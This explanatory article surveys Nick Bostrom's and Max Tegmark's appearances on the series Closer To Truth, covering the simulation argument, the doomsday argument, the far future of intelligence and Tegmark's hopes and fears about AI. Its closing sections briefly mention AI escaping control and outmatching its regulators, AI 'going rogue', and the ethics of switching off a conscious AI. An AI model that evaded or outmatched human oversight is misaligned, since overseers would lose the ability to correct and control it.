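# Nick Bostrom and Max Tegmark on Closer To Truth: superintelligence, simulation and the long-term future

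## What is Closer To Truth, and where do Bostrom and Tegmark appear in it?

Closer To Truth is an American television series and online video archive in which Robert Lawrence Kuhn interviews scientists, philosophers and theologians about the universe, the mind and the existence of God. It has run on public television since 2000. Its guests include the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark. Both are widely known for warning that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could endanger humanity, but in the television episodes they mostly talked about other subjects.

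Their warnings depend on three terms. Superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human minds in practically every field. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of permanently and drastically destroying humanity's potential, so a disaster that people survived but could never recover from would count. AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. None of these definitions mentions consciousness, the inner experience of seeing a colour or feeling pain. A machine could therefore be superintelligent and badly aligned without being conscious, or conscious and harmless. This distinction matters particularly for this series because its host came to AI through his interest in consciousness.

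### Kuhn and his programme

Kuhn was born in New York in 1944 and earned a doctorate in anatomy and brain research at the University of California, Los Angeles, in 1968. During the 1990s he was president and co-owner of the Geneva Companies, which arranged mergers and acquisitions, and he sold the firm to Citigroup in 2000. He has also advised the Chinese government for decades and written books about its leaders.

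Consciousness stayed Kuhn's main intellectual interest. In 2024 he published a long paper classifying theories of it, and the website he built from that paper now covers more than 500 theories, according to Closer To Truth's *Meet the Team*. He has tended to write about AI in terms of consciousness too. The biography on his own website, *Dr. Robert Lawrence Kuhn*, lists an essay called "The Singularity, Virtual Immortality and the Trouble with Consciousness" (the singularity is a supposed moment when machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence).

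Kuhn recorded the first season in 1999, and public stations broadcast it the following year. The early programmes were roundtables in which a handful of guests discussed one question. The 43 episodes ran over two seasons in 2000 and one in 2003. A few were about technology, such as "How Does Technology Transform Thinking?", which had Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, on its panel. Neither Bostrom nor Tegmark took part in any of these roundtables.

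The present format began in 2008. In a broadcast episode, Kuhn puts one question to several guests, whom he interviews separately. Peter Getzels, a documentary film-maker who co-created the series, directed it. An episode runs for about 27 minutes and has four to eight guests, according to Closer To Truth's *TV Series*, so each guest gets a few minutes at most. Kuhn founded, funds and chairs the Kuhn Foundation, which pays for much of the work. Outside partners have included the John Templeton Foundation, a philanthropic body, and the physics institute FQXi, according to a directory entry titled *Closer To Truth*.

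Most of what Kuhn has filmed is now online in a form that was never part of a television episode. By its own count, Closer To Truth has more than 350 episodes and more than 5,000 videos. Many of the videos are interview clips in which one guest answers one question. Others are CTT Chats, online conversations with one guest recorded outside the television episodes. Closer To Truth also offers playlists and a podcast, so the same material can appear in several forms.

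### One interview, many videos, uncertain dates

The online catalogue suggests how the makers divide up an interview. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci is one of eight guests in Closer To Truth's *What Does Transhumanism Foreshadow?*, an episode on using technology to enhance human beings. He is also the only guest in Closer To Truth's *Massimo Pigliucci*, part of a series of clips on transhumanism and AI. The simplest explanation is that Kuhn filmed one conversation and the editors used it twice.

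"Can AI Become Conscious?" is both a television episode and three online collections of six, seven and four videos. The running times in Closer To Truth's *Landscape of Consciousness* total about two hours and 25 minutes for the three collections, compared with just under 27 minutes each for other episodes of the same season. If the episode was about as long as those and drew on the same interviews, less than a fifth of the published conversation was broadcast.

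This recycling makes dates unreliable. A guest's remarks can have a recording date, a broadcast date and one or more upload dates, years apart. Getzels's company worked on the series from 2006, two years before the first documentary episodes aired, so some interviews in those episodes may be that old. Listings also differ. Episode Calendar's *Closer to Truth* puts "The Multiverse: What's Real?", an episode with Tegmark, in season 21 and dates it 9 November 2017. TV Guide's *Closer to Truth Season 18 Episodes* puts it in season 18 and dates it 22 May 2026, which is probably the date of a repeat. The season numbers differ apparently because Episode Calendar counts the three roundtable seasons.

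On 17 December 2025 Closer To Truth released a podcast episode called "Is Mathematics Invented or Discovered?", which is also the title of its 48th documentary episode, from the fourth season. The podcast's guests are Roger Penrose, Stephen Wolfram, Tegmark, David Gross and George Lakoff, but the usual cast list for episode 48 includes only Penrose and Wolfram from that group. Either the editors assembled a new programme under the old title or one of the lists is wrong.

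An upload date therefore shows only that a guest said something no later than that day. This makes opinions about AI harder to judge, because a remark that seems far-sighted or outdated for its upload date may have been neither when the guest made it.

### The two guests

Bostrom is a Swedish-born philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), a bestseller about the dangers of advanced AI. He directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University from 2005 until it closed in April 2024, and now works at the Macrostrategy Research Initiative, which he founded. He introduced the concept of existential risk in a 2002 paper and the simulation argument in a 2003 paper. The simulation argument holds that at least one of three propositions is true, the third being that we almost certainly live in a computer simulation.

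Tegmark is a professor of physics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where he has taught since 2004. He became known for his work in cosmology, in which he used measurements of galaxies and of radiation left over from the early universe to test models of how the universe developed. He later also turned to AI. He co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which works to reduce the dangers of powerful technologies, and wrote *Life 3.0*, a book about the future of intelligence.

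Bostrom and Tegmark had worked together before the documentary episodes began. Bostrom's *Curriculum Vitae* lists a 2005 *Nature* paper, "How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?", with Tegmark as co-author. But they never shared an episode of the numbered series, and Kuhn used them very differently.

Bostrom appears in three of the 280 episodes that make up the first 22 documentary seasons. "Could Our Universe Be a Fake?" (number 10) is about simulated worlds and also features Minsky, the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, the novelist David Brin and the astronomer Martin Rees. "Arguing for Agnosticism?" (75) is about belief in God. "What Is the Doomsday Argument?" (197) is about a probabilistic argument for expecting early human extinction. None of the three has superintelligence as its main subject. Bostrom had already written about it when the documentary format started (he dates his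 paper "How Long Before Superintelligence?" to 1998), so the omission reflects what Kuhn wanted to ask on television. Bostrom later discussed the subject in a chat that Closer To Truth released as "Nick Bostrom on Superintelligence and the Future of AI".

Tegmark appears in 19 episodes, or 20 if his place in the mathematics programme above is original.

| Subject | Tegmark's broadcast episodes, with their numbers |
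|---|---|
| The cosmos and multiple universes | "How Vast is the Cosmos?" (2), "How Many Universes Exist?" (16), "Why the Cosmos?" (52), "What would Multiple Universes Mean?" (59), "Will the Universe Ever End?" (160), "Must Multiple Universes Exist?" (177), "The Multiverse: What's Real?" (222) |
| Space, time, quanta and information | "Marvels of Space-Time" (83), "Time at Sea" (131), "What is Information" (172), "Observing Quanta, Observing Nature?" (216) |
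| Mathematics | "Why is Mathematics True & Beautiful?" (271), "Why the 'Unreasonable Effectiveness' of Mathematics?" (273) |
| Existence and ultimate questions | "Asking Ultimate Questions" (65), "Why Anything at All?" (156) |
| Deception in nature and society | "How to Decipher Deception in Evolution?" (266), "How Does Deception Affect Human Behavior?" (267) |
| Consciousness | "Does Consciousness Require a Radical Explanation?" (225) |
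| The human future | "Science and the Future of Humanity" (221) |

Thirteen of the 19 are about physics, cosmology or mathematics. Only the last one in the table has a title suggesting that it covers where technology might take humanity.

The biographies on the programme's website partly fit this picture. In August 2026, Closer To Truth's *Nick Bostrom* page described *Superintelligence* and its influence on the debate about AI, but still presented Bostrom as head of the Oxford institute, which had closed more than two years earlier. The *Max Tegmark* page covered only cosmology and left out the Future of Life Institute and *Life 3.0*.

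That is weak evidence of editorial judgement, because nobody seems to have updated Tegmark's biography or the programme's television page for years. The latest event in the biography is an honour from 2012, and in July 2026 the television page still listed 22 seasons, when there had been 33. The shorter description beside one of his clips, which Closer To Truth files under "Physics of Consciousness", does mention his work on AI.

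### What the episode titles show

Episode titles are a better guide to what Kuhn thought was worth a half-hour episode. Of the 280 numbered episodes, 22 have "conscious" or "consciousness" in the title, or 23 if "How the Subconscious Affects Us" is included. The word "God", in one form or another, appears in 78. No title contains "AI", "artificial intelligence", "computer", "machine" or "robot". Three refer to intelligence or intelligent beings, one in connection with the far future of the universe and two with extraterrestrials.

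This kind of count misses many episodes on the mind, such as "Can Brain Explain Mind?", so 22 understates the programme's interest in consciousness. It can also miss discussion of AI. Episode 208 is a tribute to Minsky, and episode 270 asks "What Would Transhuman Brains Mean?" Kurzweil, who has written at length about machines overtaking people, is a guest in "Can Brain Explain Mind?" and several other episodes. In the clip on the physics of consciousness, Tegmark brings up AI to ask whether an advanced system would be conscious and whether we should feel guilty about switching it off. The count shows only that no episode title in 22 seasons announced AI as its question.

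That changed later. Closer To Truth gave season 23 to the philosophy of biology and season 24 to Eastern religious and philosophical traditions. Neither theme had an obvious connection to the subject, although the makers introduced the episode on transhumanism by saying that AI now frames humanity's future. Season 28 then included an episode on machine consciousness. Its description, in Closer To Truth's *Can AI Become Conscious?*, lists "AI going rogue and harming humanity" as one of several issues raised by the debate over AI consciousness. So at least one broadcast title names AI, and it concerns whether an AI could have experiences. The distributor's publicity for the programmes on theories of consciousness, *Closer To Truth’s Landscape of Conciousness*, presents AI consciousness and life after death as the implications of most interest.

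The topic menu on Closer To Truth's website shows similar priorities. In July 2026 it had no heading for AI, but it had one called "Universe as Simulation?" under the deep laws of nature. Consciousness had a branch with eight headings, extrasensory perception had a branch with two, and plant sentience had one heading.

A visitor could still find the subject further down the page or elsewhere. Besides the clips on transhumanism, the makers had compiled a playlist, Closer To Truth's *AI and Transhumanism*, on what they call the "philosophical and metaphysical dimensions" of both. Kuhn's separate website on theories of consciousness has a page, Closer To Truth's *AI Consciousness*, which describes the question as "a serious matter of global concern". The videos recommended on the page with the menu included "Is AI Control Impossible?", a nine-minute conversation with the computer scientist Roman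 Yampolskiy.

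## What did Bostrom argue about simulated worlds and human extinction?

Two of Bostrom's three Closer To Truth episodes, "Could Our Universe Be a Fake?" and "What Is the Doomsday Argument?", cover arguments that start from a count of people. Bostrom stands by his own simulation argument but has doubts about the doomsday argument, which other people devised.

### The episode on simulated worlds

Kuhn's *Is Our Universe a Fake?*, a 2015 article for Space.com, is based on the episode. In it, Kuhn admitted that the idea of a simulated universe had seemed "sophomoric" to him before he discussed it with his guests. Bostrom told him to imagine a very advanced civilization that writes a detailed computer simulation of people, including its own ancestors. The program would simulate their brains too, down to the neurons and synapses, whereas people in the film *The Matrix* have real brains that receive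 false signals.

Kuhn summarised Bostrom's argument as a choice between three options:

- All civilizations become extinct before they reach technological maturity, the stage at which a civilization has nearly all the technology that physical law allows.
- All technologically mature civilizations lose interest in creating simulations.
- Humanity is living in a computer simulation.

The simulation hypothesis, the claim that we live in a simulation, is only one of Bostrom's three options, and he did not say that it is true.

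Some other guests were more taken with the hypothesis. Brin suggested that it might really be 2050, or even billions of years later, and that people might be living in a simulation of the early 21st century. Kurzweil said that information is the fundamental reality and that the universe is a computer, so a precise simulation would hardly differ from the real thing. He joked that our universe might be a school science project in another one.

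### How the simulation argument works

Bostrom's 2003 paper has a formula for the share of all people with human-type experiences who live in simulations:

simulated share = fN / (fN + 1)

Here f is the fraction of civilizations at our level that reach technological maturity. Each mature civilization runs an average of N ancestor simulations, which are simulations of its own past. Every civilization has one real history, the 1 in the formula, and adds an average of fN simulated ones.

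Suppose one civilization in a hundred matures (f = 0.01) and N is 10,000. Then fN is 100 and the share is 100/101, or about 99%. A hundred civilizations have a hundred real histories between them, and the one that matures adds 10,000 simulated ones.

The share is low only if fN is low, either because hardly any civilizations mature (low f) or because those that do run hardly any simulations (low N). Otherwise, nearly everyone with experiences like ours is in a simulation. Bostrom expects N to be enormous unless mature civilizations choose not to run simulations. He estimates that the computers of a single planet could simulate the entire mental history of humankind by using less than a millionth of their capacity for one second.

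Bostrom needs a further step, which he calls the bland indifference principle, to get from the share of people who are simulated to the chance that we are. If 99% of people with experiences like ours live in simulations, and we have no evidence about which group we belong to, we should be 99% confident that we live in one. Some people reply that we may be early and nobody has built the simulations yet. Bostrom (2025) answers in *The Simulation Argument FAQ* that simulated people could say the same, and that if everybody guessed they were early, almost everybody would be wrong.

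In *A Patch for the Simulation Argument*, Bostrom and Kulczycki (2011) pointed out a mistake in the formula, which works only if civilizations that run simulations have about as many people before maturity as those that do not. In a world with just two civilizations, one could mature after a billion births and run 100 simulations of its past, adding 100 billion simulated people. The other could have 10 trillion births without ever maturing. The formula would put the share of people who are simulated at 98%, but the true share would be about 1%.

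Bostrom and Kulczycki proposed two repairs. First, they showed that the argument still works if the average populations differ by no more than a factor of a million, which would allow a civilization that never runs simulations to have 100 million billion people. Second, they compared only people at the same point in history, ranking them by how close their births were to the invention of the first one-megahertz processor. Each history has at most one person with the rank of one billion, so a very long history no longer counts for more than a short one. Either repair seems good enough, because a civilization would have to last an extraordinarily long time without advanced computers to upset the result.

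### Could anyone build such a simulation, or notice it?

Rees told Kuhn that the idea was "a bit flaky" but fascinating, and that the real question was how powerful computers could become. Astronomers already use computers to simulate collisions between galaxies. Rees thought that computers in the far future might be able to simulate "a fairly large fraction of a world".

Bostrom says that a simulation would need only enough detail to convince the people inside it. It could leave out distant or microscopic objects until somebody looked at them, much as a video game draws only what the player can see. He therefore thinks that the astrophysicist Franco Vazza, who argued in 2025 that it is nearly impossible that we live in a simulation, missed the point by estimating what a complete simulation would require. Simulated civilizations might run simulations of their own and use up ever more computing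 power, but Bostrom says that the simulators could step in to stop them.

This reply makes the hypothesis harder to test. Minsky told Kuhn that we might notice rounding errors in the laws of physics, which would show "the grain of the computer". Brin suggested that the programmers might have left "back doors" in the software. In 2014, Beane, Davoudi and Savage made a proposal similar to Minsky's, to look in high-energy cosmic rays for signs that space is a grid. But simulators who simulate only what people notice would not need a grid, and Bostrom adds that they could correct a mistake by editing the memory of anyone who saw it. Finding no glitches would therefore be very little evidence against the hypothesis.

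Bostrom thinks we should probably not run a decisive test of whether we live in a simulation, even if we could design one. The simulators may want to know how unsimulated civilizations develop. A simulation would be less useful for that once its inhabitants found out they were in one, so the simulators might shut it down.

### Davies and the problem of simulated physics

Kuhn's article also includes an objection from the physicist Paul Davies, who isn't on the usual cast list for the episode. Davies had already cited Bostrom's paper in a newspaper article, which Brian Weatherson discussed in *Philosophy in the Newspapers* (2004).

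Davies argued against the multiverse, the theory that ours is one of a vast number of universes. If every possible universe exists, he said, some of them contain civilizations that can simulate whole worlds. Simulated universes take fewer resources to make than real ones, so there are far more of them, and we are probably in one. But then the laws of physics that we observe are simulated too. Physicists infer the multiverse from those laws, so the theory undermines its own evidence.

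The same worry seems to apply to Bostrom, whose estimates of future computing power also rest on the physics we observe. The philosopher Jonathan Birch, in *On the Simulation Argument and Selective Skepticism*, argued that this kind of selective doubt leaves no good reason to believe the conclusion. Bostrom replies that if we are in a simulation, one of his three options is already true. If we are not, we can trust our physics, and the usual reasoning from it leads to the conclusion that at least one of the three is true.

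I think that reply works for Bostrom because he is defending only the claim that at least one option is true.

It does not help the case for the multiverse, which would still lose its evidence if our physics were simulated. But Davies's own reasoning has a gap. If there are infinitely many universes, there may be infinitely many real people and infinitely many simulated ones, and then it has no clear meaning to say that one group outnumbers the other. Bostrom accepts that his argument needs a way to compare densities in that case, and Davies's argument needs one too.

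### Kuhn's five premises

Kuhn broke the argument down into five premises:

1. Other intelligent civilizations exist.
2. Their technologies grow exponentially.
3. They do not all go extinct.
4. No universal ban or barrier prevents simulations.
5. Consciousness can be simulated.

He agreed that if all five premises are true, we are probably living in a simulation. He also thought that rejecting a premise means rejecting it for every civilization, at all times and in all universes, which made no sense to him. Yet he did not believe we live in a simulation, and concluded that "something's amiss" in how people think about reality.

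The difficulty comes partly from the word "all", because *The Simulation Argument* (Bostrom, 2009) says only that "almost all" civilizations die out or lose interest. Kuhn wrote that if even one civilization anywhere could run such simulations, we would almost certainly be in one, but that depends on how rare such civilizations are and how many simulations they run. If one civilization in a million matures and runs 1,000 simulations, fN is 0.001 and only about 0.1% of people are simulated. If it runs a billion, the share is 99.9%. So a few exceptions need not matter, but they would have to be very rare or run very few simulations if N can be as large as Bostrom thinks.

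Kuhn's list also includes conditions the argument doesn't need. Aliens aren't necessary, because if humanity were the only civilization and later ran N simulations of its past, the simulated share would be N/(N + 1). Exponential growth in technology isn't necessary either, since a civilization that matured slowly could run just as many simulations.

Kuhn had doubts about the premise about consciousness. He wrote that it was "not obvious" to him that copying all the physical states of a brain would also reproduce the mind. When he asked Rees whether human-level consciousness could be simulated, Rees said it might take a superhuman intelligence to answer.

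Bostrom assumes substrate independence, the claim that a mind depends on the pattern of information processing and not on the material that carries it out. He told the physicist Sean Carroll, in *Nick Bostrom on Anthropic Selection and Living in a Simulation*, that he thought most philosophers of mind and computer scientists accepted this, and that he took it for granted in his 2003 paper. None of the 19 questions in his 2025 FAQ is about whether it is true.

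For Kuhn, the best way to avoid the conclusion that we are simulated is to suppose that a law of nature prevents computers from being conscious. Simulated people would then have no experiences, so we could tell from our own that we were not among them. Such a law would apply everywhere, which makes it less strange than every civilization in the universe happening to make the same choice about simulations.

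Kuhn can accept the simulation argument and reject the simulation hypothesis if he accepts one of the other two options. Bostrom gives the hypothesis a "substantial probability" and usually declines to name a figure, though Harris, in *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, cites a 2005 piece by Bostrom for an estimate of about 20%. Bostrom says people often find one of the three options obvious but disagree about which, and he thinks many of them are overconfident.

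Kuhn's article also discusses God. Bostrom said that simulators would resemble a creator in some ways, since they would have made our world and could intervene in it, but they would not need infinite minds. The simulation hypothesis is compatible with both theism and atheism. Kuhn noted that it also leaves open who created the simulators.

### The doomsday argument

The guests in the later episode are Bostrom, Rees, the philosopher John Leslie and the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott. Closer to Truth's *What is the Doomsday Argument?* describes the episode's subject as "an odd argument" that uses "raw statistics" to justify worries about the end of the world. A bibliography lists Bostrom's *What is the doomsday argument?* (2016) as an online item dated 3 October, but Kuhn may have filmed it earlier.

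The physicist Brandon Carter thought of the argument first, and Leslie developed it in his book *The End of the World* (1996). Bostrom's *A Primer on the Doomsday Argument* introduces it with thought experiments about people in cubicles. In one, a coin toss decides whether there are people in cubicles 1 to 10 or in cubicles 1 to 100. You wake up in a cubicle and find that it is number 7. The chance of getting that number is one in ten if there are ten people, but one in a hundred if there are a hundred, so you should now be about 91% confident that there are ten.

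The doomsday argument applies the same reasoning to the order of human births. Suppose it is equally likely at first that the total number of humans who will ever live is 100 billion or 100 trillion. Our birth rank, or place in the order of births, is around 50 billion. The chance of having that rank is one in 100 billion if the total is small and one in 100 trillion if it is large. The first chance is 1,000 times greater, so the odds move from even to 1,000 to 1 for the smaller total. Schwarz works through this example in *Reasoning about doom* and gets a probability of about 99.9% for the smaller total.

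The starting odds don't have to be even. If we initially gave the smaller total only a 10% chance, our birth rank would still raise that chance to about 99%.

Gott's version does not need starting odds. If we are at a random point in the order of births, there is a 95% chance that we are not in the first or last 2.5%. The number of future births is then between 1/39 and 39 times the number so far. With 60 billion past births, that means between 1.5 billion and 2.3 trillion more.

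All this assumes that we should reason as if we were a random sample from a group of observers. Bostrom calls this the self-sampling assumption, and he calls the group the reference class. If the reference class leaves out our distant descendants, perhaps because they will be too different from us, our early birth rank is no longer surprising.

Schwarz also objects that there are many possible totals besides 100 billion and 100 trillion. If we start by treating every total up to an enormous limit as equally likely, a particular large total becomes much less probable than a particular small one, but there are far more large totals. We also know more about humanity than our birth rank, including that its population has been growing. These points undermine the 99.9% figure, but they don't solve the basic puzzle. Schwarz imagines a device that will either destroy humanity or guarantee its survival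 for millions of years, depending on whether an unknown digit of a physical constant is even or odd. Here there are only two possibilities, and the argument still makes doom almost certain.

Mark Greenberg called the argument a "probabilistic illusion" in *Apocalypse Not Just Now*, his review of Leslie's book for the London Review of Books. But critics disagree about where the argument goes wrong, and Bostrom told Carroll that many of their objections lead to absurd results in other cases.

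### A way to cancel the shift, and what it costs

One response, the self-indication assumption, removes the doomsday conclusion. Under this assumption, our existence is evidence that many observers exist, as if a larger population offered more chances to be born. A total of 100 trillion is 1,000 times as large as 100 billion, so our existence moves the odds from even to 1,000 to 1 for the larger total. Our birth rank then moves them by the same factor in the opposite direction, so the odds are even again and we have learned nothing about when humanity will end.

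Bostrom objects that this assumption has implausible consequences. He asked Carroll to imagine that physicists have two theories of the universe, one with a trillion trillion observers and the other with a trillion times more. A simple $20,000 experiment would show which is right. A philosopher who accepts the self-indication assumption tells them not to bother, because the theory with more observers is already a trillion times more likely. Bostrom calls this person the presumptuous philosopher and finds the philosopher's confidence about as hard to accept as the doomsday conclusion.

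Bostrom tells a similar story about the self-sampling assumption, in which Adam and Eve know that if they have a child, billions of people will follow. Ordinarily the chance of pregnancy would be 10%. But if billions of people were to follow, it would be extraordinary for them to be the first two, so they conclude that Eve will almost certainly not become pregnant. Since this seems absurd as well, Bostrom is reluctant to accept either assumption in its simple form. He has explored the idea that different observers should use different reference classes, but told Carroll that the area is still murky.

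Bostrom can doubt the doomsday argument and still accept the simulation argument because the simulation argument needs a weaker principle. Under that principle, we should think ourselves equally likely to be any of a group of people only if our evidence doesn't tell us which of them we are. The doomsday argument compares us with people who would know they were born much later.

### What the arguments imply about existential risk

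The simulation argument links our prospects to the other two options but does not give a probability of extinction. If we discovered that some danger destroys nearly every advanced civilization, Bostrom says, we should think extinction more likely and a simulation less likely. If we came close to technological maturity with no such danger in sight, a simulation would become more likely. In the formula, a civilization that dies out counts the same as one that survives but never matures, because both keep f low. For humanity, either could count as an existential catastrophe.

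The doomsday argument, if it is sound, makes early extinction much more likely than the ordinary evidence suggests, but prevention would still help. In the earlier example, a 10% risk becomes about 99%. If we could cut the ordinary risk to 1%, the adjusted risk would fall to about 91%, and our chance of survival would rise from roughly 1% to 9%. Bostrom's *Primer* also says, without using these figures, that reducing threats may be even more urgent if the argument is right.

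Neither argument identifies AI as the cause of extinction. In the simulation argument, anything that stops civilizations from maturing has the same effect, and Bostrom's FAQ mentions superintelligent AI mainly as a tool for making simulations convincing. The doomsday argument takes its estimate of the ordinary risk from elsewhere. The *Primer* lists nuclear and biological war, a meteorite, a runaway greenhouse effect, self-replicating nanomachines and an accident in particle physics as possible threats. It does not mention AI, although Bostrom says there are probably dangers nobody has thought of yet.

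## How far could intelligence spread, and what did Tegmark expect of AI?

In the 26th documentary episode, "What's the Far Future of Intelligence in the Universe?", Kuhn asked what might become of intelligence if it avoided early extinction. His guests were Davies, Kurzweil, the physicists Freeman Dyson, Lawrence Krauss and Frank Tipler, and the philosopher Robin Collins.

Closer To Truth's *What is the Far Future of Intelligence in the Universe* introduces its subject by comparing two timescales. The universe is about 14 billion years old, but human-level intelligence emerged on Earth within tens or hundreds of thousands of years. The program asks whether non-biological intelligence will dominate as computing power grows exponentially.

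The episode came out again as a podcast on 22 April 2026. This is presumably the original programme, since Closer To Truth names the same six guests in the podcast notes and Radio and Podcast's *What Is The Far Future Of Intelligence* lists a running time of 27 minutes and one second. Dyson had died in 2020.

### Could thinking go on for ever?

Dyson, Krauss and Tipler had all published work on whether intelligence could last for ever, and disagreed. Much of the dispute is about energy. Erasing one bit of information at temperature T releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and ln 2 is about 0.69. At room temperature, around 300 kelvin, one joule is enough for at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures. At 3 kelvin, close to the present temperature of empty space, the limit is 100 times higher. A civilization with a fixed store of energy could therefore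 do more thinking if it waited for the universe to cool.

A computer that never erased anything could avoid this energy use. But a finite memory has a limited number of possible states, so the computer would eventually have to repeat itself.

In his 1979 paper "Time Without End", Dyson proposed a way to keep thinking for ever. He assumed that the universe would go on expanding and cooling, and that a mind could work at any temperature if it worked slowly enough. In his model, halving the temperature halves the speed of thought and cuts the power needed to a quarter, so each thought takes half as much energy. If a community lives each year of experience at half the temperature of the year before, and the first year uses one unit of energy, the second uses half a unit and the third a quarter. The total never exceeds two units, however many years follow.

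The difficulty is waste heat. In Dyson's model, the heat that thinking produces falls with the square of the temperature, but the most heat a body can radiate falls with the cube. Below a certain temperature, a mind that never stopped thinking could not shed its heat fast enough. Dyson's solution was for the community to hibernate, which meant it would stop thinking for long periods but keep radiating heat. These periods would grow longer as it cooled. He calculated that a society as complex as present-day humanity could last forever on about as much energy as the Sun emits in eight hours.

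In 1998 astronomers announced that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. Krauss and his fellow physicist Glenn Starkman used this to argue against Dyson's plan in "Life, the Universe, and Nothing" (2000). Acceleration carries distant galaxies out of reach, so a civilization can collect only a finite amount of energy. Dyson's plan needs only a finite amount, but a universe that accelerates for ever also has a lowest possible temperature, because its horizon gives off very faint radiation. That temperature is about 2 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin at the present estimate of the acceleration. Once the community had cooled that far, the energy needed for each thought would stop falling, and a finite store of energy would allow only a finite number of thoughts.

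Krauss and Starkman also had objections that would apply even without acceleration. A hibernating creature needs some kind of alarm clock, which uses energy. Quantum theory allows a finite system only certain energy levels, so a cold enough mind could no longer make the tiny changes that thinking requires. Dyson replied that the energy-level objection applied to digital minds but not to analogue ones, such as the intelligent gas cloud in Fred Hoyle's novel *The Black Cloud*.

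The argument from acceleration is harder to avoid because it does not depend on what minds are like, but it holds only if the acceleration continues at a steady rate, which nobody can check. A finite future could still be immense, since one joule would be enough for about 5 × 10⁵² erasures at the lowest temperature.

Tipler's theory required the opposite kind of universe, one that would stop expanding and collapse. In *The Physics of Immortality* (1994), he argued that intelligence in such a universe could think infinitely many thoughts. Rising temperatures would make each thought take more energy. But space could collapse faster in some directions than in others, and the resulting temperature differences would supply energy even faster than the energy needed per thought increased. Minds living then would experience an endless life within a finite period, and Tipler expected them to resurrect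 everyone who had ever lived by simulating them.

The discovery of acceleration counts heavily against this, because an accelerating universe shows no sign of collapsing. Tipler later suggested that intelligent life would itself cancel the acceleration, so the theory depends on an engineering feat that nobody knows to be possible. Closer To Truth calls his ideas "cosmological speculations" on the page for his clip, and lists the far future of humans as one of the clip's three topics. He had discussed the subject on the programme since 2000, when he joined a roundtable called "Will Intelligence Fill This Universe?"

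The accelerating expansion of the universe also limits how far intelligence could spread. A spacecraft that left today at almost the speed of light could never reach a galaxy now more than about 16 billion light years away. The observable universe extends about 46 billion light years in every direction, so only about 4% of its volume is within reach. Kurzweil predicts in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) that machine intelligence will eventually spread through the universe and turn its matter into computers. Unless that intelligence can travel faster than light, it could never reach most of the galaxies we can see.

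### Tegmark on the best and worst outcomes

Tegmark was not in that episode, but he talked about the far future in an interview clip on transhuman brains, which are brains enhanced with electronics and AI. Closer To Truth uploaded the clip, which runs for less than nine minutes, on 20 December 2022. Mind Matters' *Physicist Max Tegmark Worries About Intelligent AI's "Suffering"* includes extracts from it. That article is a hostile commentary from a centre that defends what it calls "human exceptionalism". Tegmark isn't on the cast list for Episode 270, "What Would Transhuman Brains Mean?", although he is in two other episodes of the same season. His remarks may therefore have gone out only online.

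In the clip, Tegmark says that the quest for more intelligent non-biological minds will become either "the best thing ever to happen to humanity" or the worst. He says that everything he loves about civilization is a product of human intelligence. If people can amplify that intelligence, by upgrading their brains or building AI, they can solve problems they can't solve today. Life could then flourish for billions of years, on Earth and throughout much of the cosmos.

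Whether or not life can last forever, a civilization would not need Dyson's hibernation to last for billions of years, because the smallest stars will shine for trillions. It is more doubtful that intelligence could spread through "much" of the cosmos, since so many galaxies are already out of reach.

Tegmark also made this case in a radio interview, Science Friday's *What Would An A.I.-Influenced Society Look Like In 10,000 Years*, using almost the same words about civilization and intelligence. When the host, Ira Flatow, asked him about Elon Musk's view that AI is a fundamental existential risk, Tegmark said it was more interesting to ask what people could do now to make the outcome as good as possible. His Future of Life Institute drew a similar contrast in its podcast *Existential Hope in 2019 and Beyond* (2018), where he was one of six guests. Humanity could destroy itself through nuclear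 war or "a poorly designed AI", or it could spread life through the universe.

The argument in the clip explains the best outcome much better than the worst. Greater intelligence helps to solve problems, but people may disagree about which problems to solve, and a machine may pursue something that none of them wanted. Tegmark described the dangers more fully in July 2022, in episode 133 of the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation (Wiblin and Harris, 2022). The episode's title refers to the "put-up-or-shut-up" resolution that had brought him to the subject.

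One danger he described there could arise even if AI obeys people. He asked listeners to picture their least favourite political leader running whichever company or organisation had the best AI, and then gradually taking control of the planet. Autonomous weapons could also give a few people enormous power. If each weapon cost as much as a phone, he said, one person could buy a million of them for a few hundred million dollars and kill a million people. The weapons would carry out orders that human soldiers sometimes refuse.

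Tegmark compared controlling AI to regulating companies. Tobacco and oil companies became rich enough to influence the governments that were supposed to restrain them. He argued that regulation may fail whenever the regulator has less power than whoever it regulates, which is a reason to be careful with an AI smarter than the people in charge of it. The comparison shows the danger of being outmatched, but not that an AI would want to escape control. Companies have an obvious motive in profit, while an AI's goals would depend on how people built it.

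### Why he thought building a mind would be easier than understanding one

In the clip on transhuman brains, Tegmark also predicts that building human-level intelligence from scratch will be easier than understanding exactly how the brain works. He compares this with flight, where engineers built aeroplanes long before anyone built a convincing mechanical bird.

Animals evolved under constraints that engineers can ignore. An animal must use little energy, be made mostly of common atoms, assemble itself and repair itself. A laptop does none of these things as well as a brain. Tegmark told Wiblin and Harris that the brain runs on 25 watts and is far better adapted to saving energy than a computer. Engineers who can supply more power may find simpler designs that evolution could not use.

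Tegmark said that engineers prefer simplicity and that evolution "doesn't care about" it. Mind Matters prints this extract but misreads him as saying that evolution prefers simplicity, and objects to that. It also argues that computers follow algorithms and that creativity is not a matter of algorithms. This would be a serious objection if no algorithm could be creative, but Mind Matters gives no reason to think so.

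The comparison with flight is good evidence that people can reproduce an ability without copying the animal that has it, but it can't show that intelligence is as easy to reproduce as flight. Tegmark had better evidence on that question. He told Wiblin and Harris that AI researchers had got surprisingly far with large networks of simulated neurons. The researchers define what counts as good performance, and a computer adjusts billions of numerical settings to improve the network's score. More data and computing power had mostly been enough to produce the systems of 2022, he said, though seven years earlier many researchers would have thought that such systems required fundamental breakthroughs in logical reasoning.

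Tegmark called this success "the worst-case scenario", since he had hoped for slower progress that would give people more insight into their machines. Instead, companies were competing to build what he called "black boxes", systems whose workings nobody understood well. If engineers can build an intelligent machine without understanding intelligence, advanced AI looks achievable but also dangerous, because they may not know what the machine will do.

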